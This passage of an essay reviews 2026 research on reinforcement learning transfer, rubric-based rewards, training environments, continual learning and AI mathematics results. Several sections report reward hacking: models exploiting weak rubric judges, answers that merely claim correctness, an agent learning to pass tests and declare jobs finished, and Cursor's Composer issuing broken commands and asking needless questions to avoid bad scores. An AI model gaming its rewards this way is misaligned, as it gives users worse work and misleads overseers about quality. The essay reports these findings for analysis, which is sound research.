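Reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with science and programming and did not lower scores on the other tests, whereas imitation made the model much worse at following instructions. Both methods greatly improved planning scores, so the original model may have scored low only because it presented its answers badly. The gains from reinforcement learning on medical questions and following instructions were under three points.

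Earlier comparisons often changed the practice questions and the scoring method together. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions and scored its answers with either an automatic checker or a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from people's preferences between them.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
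|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, learned judge | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, learned judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics considerably improved responses to open-ended requests, but much less than training on such requests directly. More checkable questions didn't close the gap. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

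The transfer from chat to mathematics is more surprising. A model that practised on chat requests, with a judge that never saw a correct answer, improved about as much on MATH500 as one that practised mathematics. It made fewer reasoning errors, so the gain didn't come only from better formatting. The judge may have learned to recognise correct reasoning to some extent. But much of the improvement also likely came from the model learning to use skills it already had, which many kinds of training could bring out. Such transfer would be large at first and then run out, and these runs were too short to show what happens afterwards. Another language model graded the open-ended test, and it may share some of the training judge's preferences.

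Evidence on whether training in one field helps in others is mixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that theory can guarantee after training. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other domain, while training on database queries lowered it for mathematics. However, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees had the impression that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others.

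Transfer can fail even between very similar tasks. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), gains from standard training on one set of programming problems didn't carry over to other programming benchmarks, but gains from methods that focus on failed attempts did. A possible reason is that failing a test proves a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass, so failures are a more reliable training signal.

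### Rubrics in place of a checker

A *rubric* is a written marking scheme. For a question about chest pain, it might add points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and subtract points for recommending a harmful drug. A language model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, which makes the model a learned judge with written instructions.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen on these scores, just as they would have on scores from an automatic checker. They also ran a smaller comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, training on about 3,500 conversations and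 testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten and sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a bare mark out of ten, a rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Work beyond human level would have no reference answer, so the 32.0% figure is more relevant to (b). GPT-4o-mini also graded the evaluations, so some of the improvement could have come from answers becoming better suited to that particular grader.

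Rubrics can also be used with automatic checkers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a result in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

### When scores and quality part

A team that includes several of the same researchers then studied how models exploit such judges (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, some with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies graded the answers again.

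Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

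The point at which more optimisation starts to lower real quality depends on the judge, so no fixed amount is safe. The training score doesn't reveal that point, since the weak judge's scores were still rising after real quality had peaked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains how to tell whether a judge is being exploited or is just generous. A fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make them rise while a better judge's scores fall. The pattern predates rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which optimising against a reward model past a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward model.

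Better judging didn't remove the problem. The three outside models preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, probably because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

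*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger split. Training Qwen3-4B against medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help.

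The main problem was that points were added up, so a reminder to drink water could earn as much as the decision to send a patient to hospital, and was far easier to produce. The researchers regrouped the criteria so that an answer earned points only by meeting a whole group, and listed faults that would cancel a group's points. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model's 54.1 was still much higher, though part of that score came from cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required.

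The damage depended on the subject. Two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in writing, and preferred it more than half the time in dialogue. In science, one judge nearly always chose the trained model and the other chose the original about 90% of the time, so a single judge's verdict there means very little.

A judge's scores can also stop distinguishing between answers during training. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually received full marks on 41.2% of questions. As with eight correct solutions to the algebra problem, the model then learns nothing from the rubric score. Some of the high marks went to answers that only claimed to be correct. One remedy is to rewrite the rubric as the model changes. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, reports that rubrics updated during training worked better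 than fixed rubrics written by people and reduced this kind of exploitation.

### Building an environment for each kind of work

Developers can also turn a job into something a program can check. A *training environment* is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with tasks and usually an automatic grader. For example, a model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a finished one.

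The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price of a simulated website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* projected that the computing power for training on one task would soon cost a few thousand dollars, so saving money on the task itself would cost more in the end. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

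At these prices, covering many occupations looks affordable. If each occupation needed 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, a thousand occupations would cost $20 billion, close to Barber and Denain's figure of $19 billion for OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. The computing power to train on all those tasks might cost as much again. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about quality than money, because it is hard to manage thousands of experts and confirm that their tasks are sound.

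But the method covers only the parts of a job that somebody can simulate and grade. A developer can copy a shop's ordering system much more easily than the behaviour of its customers. Environments therefore enlarge the set of checkable tasks covered by (a), but they don't establish (b) by themselves.

They may do more for (f), if practice in many environments helps in new ones. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in mathematics, programming, web browsing and the use of apps. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics and code, their fitted curves imply that doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the avoidable error, compared with 16% for doubling the number of tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts at each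 task. With few environments, extra tasks added almost nothing. Outside mathematics, the most useful additions were whole new apps, websites or software projects.

*Agent World Model* (2026) describes an automatic system that generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. An agent trained in 10 of the environments became much worse on outside tests, one trained in 100 improved substantially, and one trained in 526 improved further. This is good evidence that training in a variety of environments helps skills transfer between tasks that use software tools. Generating environments automatically also suggests that their price could fall substantially.

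Training with bad graders can make an agent worse. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that when an agent was trained on a flawed set of tasks, its training scores rose but its performance on other tasks fell. The agent may have learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the job finished.

### Very long tasks

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, written for Interconnects in mid-2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave several reasons to doubt that current training methods will work for tasks as long as running a shop for a year. Models training on mathematics or programming problems then generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and he was considering tasks that would take 1 million to 100 million. A single score at the end would have to guide the adjustment of every one of those tokens, and a model could pick up bad habits that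 would be hard to detect.

Long tasks also allow less practice. A model can attempt thousands of algebra problems in parallel, but a laboratory can't run thousands of week-long chemistry experiments for it. Lambert compared the problem to robotics, where training a system from start to finish by reinforcement learning is not the leading method. He also suspected that existing products hadn't been trained on whole long tasks. OpenAI's account of Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, suggested to him that the model had practised shorter browsing and programming tasks and was then prompted to carry out the longer one.

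The difficulty grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time and a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) found that the number of attempts needed for a success grows exponentially with length, both in theory and in a simulation, where one task took more than 12 million attempts. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes working out which steps deserve the credit as a central problem for the field.

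The same arithmetic gives some reason for optimism. If practice on short tasks raised the success rate of each step to 99%, a model would succeed at the hundred-step task 37% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. Lambert himself recalled that many researchers once expected mathematics training to need a score for each step, but simpler methods prevailed.

Two results from autumn 2026 partly address his doubt. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports training a research agent on tasks with up to 75 rounds of tool use. Scores rose very slowly at first, and later the agent stopped exploring too early. The researchers dealt with these problems by having the agent learn from a teacher model first, then lengthening the tasks in stages. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter agent that learned by reinforcement learning alone, on computer tasks with more than 300 rounds of tool use. Its grader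 checked each requirement separately, so an attempt could earn partial credit.

So length alone is no longer a convincing objection. But T1's tasks take place on a computer, where developers can run many copies of them, and each comes with programs that can test the result. Neither study covers tasks whose outcomes take months to appear, and splitting a reward into parts requires somebody to know what the parts are. Systems that learn from real use might avoid these problems, but they would have to wait for real results.

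### What small models can show about (b) and (f)

None of these studies shows a model passing human level on work that cannot be checked automatically, so (b) is still untested. They mostly compare small models before and after training. In the rubric experiments, the judge also had written criteria, often based on a reference answer. A company training the world's best model has no better model to act as judge. It would have to rely on human experts, on real outcomes, or on the hope that judging work is easier than doing it. That hope is reasonable for many tasks, but the medical experiments show that a judge good enough for grading may not be good enough to train against for long.

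Narrow superiority can last only if (f) fails, and the evidence doesn't suggest that (f) fails completely. Language models transfer much more of what they learn between subjects than AlphaZero did. But in Yin and colleagues' experiment, direct practice on open-ended requests worked much better than transfer from mathematics, and no experiment here tests whether practice on checkable tasks would teach a model to run a business. Partial transfer could still be enough for AI to displace human workers.

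Experiments on small models probably underestimate what frontier models can learn. A stronger model succeeds more often at hard tasks, so more of its groups of attempts contain something to reinforce, and it has more basic skills to combine. The experiments also use very little compute by industrial standards. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on eight chips.

In other ways, small models may make transfer look better than it is. Many of these experiments start from a model that has had little training after pretraining, so almost any practice brings out unused skill, whereas a frontier model has already had a lot of that practice. Larger models also don't necessarily exploit the judge less. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 percentage points,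 as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model. A much more capable model might give better answers, or it might find faults in the judge that no small model could.

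## Experiments with systems that learn from their own experience

Systems that learn from their own experience are appealing because they could correct mistakes that nobody wrote a training task for. For example, an AI shopkeeper that ordered too much milk before one holiday weekend could order less before the next. People use the phrase "learn from their own experience" for at least four methods, which change different parts of a system and get their feedback from different sources.

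| Method | What changes | Where the feedback comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or long context | The text the model reads, while its parameters stay the same | Results the system sees as it works, and people's corrections |
| Weight updates during use | The parameters, soon after each task | A score for the task, or the model's own prediction errors |
| Periodic retraining on data from deployment | The parameters of the next version | Users' behaviour, such as accepting or undoing the work |
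| Self-learning | The parameters, usually before release | A checker that scores tasks the system has set itself |

(Researchers often call a neural network's parameters its *weights*.)

### Consequences in place of a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs someone to prepare a checker. A system that learns on the job doesn't, because it can observe the results of its actions, such as whether the milk it stocks sells or goes sour. This looks like a way to exceed human level on work that is hard to check (b), but real-world consequences can come late, depend on luck, happen rarely or have many possible causes.

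Suppose a coding agent gets 2,000 test results a day, and reading a whole file before editing it raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of that size takes about 390 attempts with each method, or 780 in total, so the agent could learn this in less than half a day. Now suppose a shop manager makes four big decisions a year, such as whether to open on Sundays, and asking the staff first raises the share that turn out well from 50% to 60%. The manager would need 195 years to collect 780 results. Any of those results could also be due to something else, such as a rival shop closing.

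A company running 10,000 copies of an AI manager would collect plenty of results, 40,000 a year. But if a decision takes six months to show up in the accounts, the company would still wait six months for its first result, and a recession could distort all the results at once.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task should be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Buying something online is easy to check, but a developer can't send a thousand bots through Amazon's checkout because Amazon will block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI was slower to learn to use computers than to write code. Developers can use simulated websites instead, but nobody can build a copy of an election or a court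 case, which may take years and can't be rerun with one action changed.

Storing experience is therefore a separate problem from having a signal to learn from. A system with a perfect memory could retrieve every decision the manager made and still have no information about which were good.

### Notes and long context

Human managers don't need 195 years, partly because colleagues can tell them what went wrong as well as whether they succeeded. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much such explanations help an agent by varying the feedback while keeping the storage the same. Their agent, which used Mistral Large, handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. It could search about 700 policy documents throughout. After each request, it could write a short rule in its notes about what to do or avoid in that situation.

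When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without notes. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without notes, and it solved 22 of the 84 requests that the agent without notes had never solved.

Part of this gain came from remembering answers, because the same requests appeared four times. The feedback was also always correct, which a bank could not guarantee. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is still useful, because both agents had the same place to store what they learned. Giving Mistral Large notes written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, raised its success rate by 22 percentage points.

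In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They gave it a stream of 109 tasks in four settings and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so experience could help only with new tasks. One version of the agent kept transcripts of its past successes in its context, another updated its weights by reinforcement learning, and a third did both. The table gives success rates in per cent.

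| Setting | No learning | Weight updates | Transcripts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one software project | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Organising files through apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing queries to one database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

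Transcripts helped much more than weight updates. The agent with transcripts stopped looking up things it had already found out, such as how an app's commands worked, but it also checked its work less. In the database setting, it submitted more and more answers without running a test query first. On the last task of one run, none of its 16 attempts included a test query, whereas all 16 attempts by the agent without learning did. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking, probably because reinforcement learning favoured attempts in which the agent had caught its own mistakes.

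Updating the weights did not always help. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it would have given with hindsight. Used alone, it lowered the average success rate from 28.8% to 27.1%.

The same database task shows how an agent could learn something false from its feedback, even in a tidy experiment. All 64 attempts by four versions of the agent failed. In the published examples, the answers had the right totals, but the grader required the rows to be in an order that the task had never specified.

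The study is good evidence that experience carries over between tasks in one workplace. But a program graded every attempt, and the agent tried each task 16 times from the same starting point, while a shopkeeper gets only one attempt at each holiday weekend. The study therefore doesn't test whether a system can learn without a checker or repeated attempts.

#### How much fits in the notes

New employees often take six months to become worth their pay, and Patel considers whether a model could hold those six months in its context. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day of a researcher's work amounts to 500,000 tokens, so six months would come to more than 60 million. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the news site Transformer, puts the longest context windows at 1 to 2 million tokens. The system would have to compress its experience at least thirtyfold, and it may not know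 in advance which details will matter. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether notes help in professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles. Each task is a series of five assignments that build on one another, and a system must pass each one to reach the next. The systems could keep notes, but their weights stayed fixed. The best of the 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished the whole series in 23.3% of tasks. Explaining a failure to a system and letting it try again raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

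These scores don't show that the system failed to learn. A system that learned nothing and passed 75% of the assignments it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of the series, which is very close to the actual result. But if the later assignments are harder, the system may have learned a good deal. The scores are better evidence that the best agents still make frequent mistakes in ordinary professional work, though a language model did the grading.

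### Catastrophic forgetting

Storing experience in the weights avoids the limits of notes but raises the problem of *catastrophic forgetting*, the large loss of old skills when a neural network learns new ones. Researchers described it in 1989, and it still affects large language models.

A model with a single parameter can show why training on new data may erase older knowledge. Suppose the parameter is the number of bottles of milk a shop sells per customer. Training on records from a city shop sets it to 0.2. Training on records from a village shop then moves it to 0.5, making the model's predictions for the city badly wrong, although nothing in the village records contradicted the city figure. A large network can store both facts, but ordinary training changes whichever weights reduce the current error, including those that hold older knowledge.

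IBM's account of the subject sorts the remedies into three groups, and the milk example shows what each one costs:

- *Replay* mixes old data into the new training. With one parameter, the model would settle on about 0.35, which is wrong for both shops, though a larger network can do better. Somebody also has to keep the old data or regenerate it.
- *Regularisation* limits changes to weights that matter for old skills. Protecting the city's 0.2 would stop the model from learning about the village.
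- *Extra capacity* gives the new skill weights of its own. A second parameter solves the milk problem completely, but the system has to know which one to use, and it grows with every new skill.

A popular version of the last remedy is *low-rank adaptation*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. It works for small changes but not for large ones, just as sticky notes couldn't turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

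Notes don't damage the model's existing skills, since they don't change its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends them for this reason, and because developers have no reliable way to undo a bad weight update. But new notes can still displace old ones.

#### Nested Learning and Hope

An ordinary transformer takes in new text immediately through its attention mechanism, but its weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google researchers, proposes learning at speeds between these two extremes. Its model, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different rates as it reads. Fast blocks adapt to new material but soon overwrite it, while slow blocks keep it longer, so the system can partly recover what a fast block has lost from a slower one.

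To measure forgetting, the researchers had models learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. When an ordinary model learned the two languages one after the other, its scores fell almost to the level it reached with pretraining alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately. Hope also forgot less than several older methods when learning between 70 and 150 categories of text in stages.

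The experiments on learning in stages used adapted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. Versions that the researchers trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion. The largest of these Hope models averaged 58.0 on a set of language tests, compared with 53.4 for an ordinary transformer, but was much worse at exact recall. When several similar items were hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope found the right one 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a transformer. A variant of Hope that kept the attention mechanism scored 60.8%.

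Hope reduces forgetting considerably in small tests. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". Behrouz doubted that the work would be enough by itself, and an architect at IBM said the results do not solve forgetting.

Even a complete solution would solve only the storage problem. Hope's fast weights change to reduce errors in reproducing what the model has read, regardless of whether its decisions turned out well. If a supplier gave the AI shopkeeper the same false excuse three times, Hope might help it remember the excuse perfectly, but these updates wouldn't train it to stop accepting the excuse.

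### Systems that prepare their own training

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL; Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) goes further, because the model learns how to teach itself. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage of text and had it write a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage. They then trained the model on this list and tested it on questions about the passage, with the passage hidden. The model wrote five self-edits for each passage, and the researchers trained it to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

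| Training material | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after SEAL's training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After reading a passage once, the model could later recall almost nothing from it, but rewriting the passage helped a lot. After two rounds of practice, the small model wrote better study material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did. In a second experiment, the model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It solved 72.5% with SEAL and 20% without SEAL's training, but the test used only eight puzzles, all selected because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

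SEAL's feedback came from questions and answers that somebody had written for each passage. Producing the feedback also took a lot of computation. Scoring one self-edit meant updating a model and testing it, which took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 self-edits would take two to three hours if run one after another. SEAL also does nothing to prevent forgetting, and its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned from later ones.

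*Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes gaining knowledge from improving the process of gaining it, and counts only the latter as recursive self-improvement. SEAL does a little of this, since the model gets better at preparing its own training material, but the gains shrank after two rounds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) observes that the model chooses only the training data and some settings, while people set the rule that updates the weights.

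#### Self-play without human tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also does without human questions. One model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples.

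The setter gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts is worth 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight is worth 0.125. This pushes the setter towards puzzles that the solver can only just solve, and those puzzles get harder as the solver improves. It also steers the setter away from puzzles on which every attempt gets the same score, because reinforcement learning can't learn anything from them.

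With this method, two 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points in mathematics, which they hadn't practised. Averaged over mathematics and programming, the best version beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems by 1.8 points. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. This is some evidence that checkable skills carry over to other subjects (f), though both subjects here were checkable.

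The system needs no human data because the Python interpreter, the program that runs the code, can check that each puzzle is sound and produce the right answer using very little computing power. The rules of chess played the same role for AlphaZero. A model could invent a thousand difficult suppliers and practise negotiating with them, but nothing in the data centre could show how a real supplier would respond. Self-learning therefore removes the need for people to write the tasks, but it still requires a way to check the answers.

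### Products that learn from their users

Companies can also collect feedback from real use and retrain on it. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, does this with two products. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes one of them, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor learns almost immediately whether the programmer accepted each suggestion shown.

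*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, extends the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into scores, and trains the next version on them. According to a summary by daily.dev, a new version comes out every five hours. The training increased how often users kept the agent's edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

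These gains are modest, but they come from a commercial product with real users. Composer's training also showed that feedback from the world can be as easy to exploit as a learned judge. Composer learned to issue broken commands, which spared it a bad score, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, because users couldn't reject edits it hadn't made.

Retraining every five hours also favours consequences that appear quickly. Cursor can soon see whether a programmer kept an edit, but needs much longer to find out whether the edit made the program harder to maintain. This kind of retraining will therefore encourage a quick fix that pleases users today even if it causes trouble next year. The method should transfer well to customer support or translation, where users react at once, and much less well to choosing a site for a new shop, because the results take longer to appear.

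Patel complains that AI companies waste what their models could learn in use. He says 30% to 50% of their computing power goes to serving users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the models. Cursor is an exception, but it works in a field with unusually good feedback on whether the model's output worked. In other fields, companies may be able to tell from millions of recorded conversations what people asked for, but not whether the advice worked.

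### How close is human-like learning?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, believe that learning from experience will take AI beyond what it can learn from human data. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarises their history of the field, in which an era of simulation was followed by an era of human data that began with GPT-3. They date the era of experience from 2024, with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They expect agents in this era to act in the world over long periods, with rewards based on the effects of their actions instead of human judgement.

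AlphaProof is an odd example for Silver and Sutton to choose, since its experience came from a formal proof system that could check every step. It shows that AI can get very far by learning from experience where checking is easy (a), which was never much in doubt. Their larger claim is about domains where feedback comes from the real world, and AlphaProof gives no evidence about those.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of a Sequoia Capital podcast, they called synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. This is a strong objection to a simulated shop but a weak one to Absolute Zero, which uses a real Python interpreter. Sutton also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He may be right, but the shopkeeper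 would still have to find out which of its decisions were good.

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, AI companies have no reason to spend billions training them on spreadsheets and web browsers beforehand. If models won't, human-level AI isn't close. His best example is a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training system for every small task of this kind would never pay. Human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few remarks.

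The example is convincing, but the dilemma is less so. Companies might train models on common tools simply because doing so once is cheaper than having every copy learn them separately, as Patel partly concedes. Earlier training may also be what makes quick learning possible. The agent that gained 20 percentage points from transcripts could use them only because it could already read code and follow instructions. In his June 2026 essay, Patel leaves open whether enough training on checkable tasks would produce a model that learns anything else within its context.

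He also finds it very implausible that automated researchers could discover human-like learning while lacking it themselves. This is a weak objection to recursive self-improvement, because inventors often build things that can do what they can't, as when AlphaZero's developers built a system that plays Go better than they do.

Some people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

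With less than a month of 2026 left, the published evidence doesn't support Douglas's forecast. In October and November, researchers were still comparing basic ways of storing experience, and they got their best results by leaving old transcripts in the context. Nobody has published a system that learns an unfamiliar job over months by updating its own weights without losing other skills. "Satisfying" is vague enough that somebody could apply it to Cursor's frequent retraining, or to agents that keep useful notes. But Patel's forecast from December 2025 fits the evidence better. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years.

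Amodei could still be right that the problem is easier than it looks, if notes and longer contexts are enough. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The large gains from transcripts are some evidence for his view.

However, continual learning by itself might not give a system general skill. A model with an endless, reliable memory would know everything that had happened in a shop but might still run it badly. So far, models have gained their most impressive skills through reinforcement learning on tasks and checkers that people prepared. To become excellent at an unusual job, a system might have to prepare such practice for itself, as Absolute Zero does for programming, but it would again lack a checker. Early continual-learning systems will probably change only a small set of added weights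 for each customer, so that many customers can share one model on the same chips. These systems may learn a firm's habits well without acquiring any deep new skill.

That could still displace a lot of workers, because many jobs depend on knowledge of one workplace, and notes and corrections already help agents with that. It would do less to help AI surpass the best people in fields such as management. Patel expects that the first thousand AI consultants will each learn a great deal but the millionth will rarely see anything new, so even pooling the experience of many copies will bring diminishing returns. For a while, learning from experience may even widen the gap between checkable and uncheckable work, because programmers accept or reject suggestions millions of times a day, while the shopkeeper has to wait for the annual accounts.

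## Test results on checkable and uncheckable tasks

Most of the training experiments used small models. Tests of the leading models show the results of much longer training, but not which part of the training produced them. If skills never spread from checkable work to other work (f), AI's scores would rise in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere. If skills spread slowly, the other scores would rise too, but later.

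### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI passing human level. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

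OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao reported on his blog that in November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can happen without an outside force.

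The broadest evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Mathematicians had worked on these problems and failed to solve them. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many candidates.

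About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a checker like this can do. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, or about 250,000 pages, which would take about two years of full-time work to read at a minute a page. But within a day, both the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of established results, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale*).

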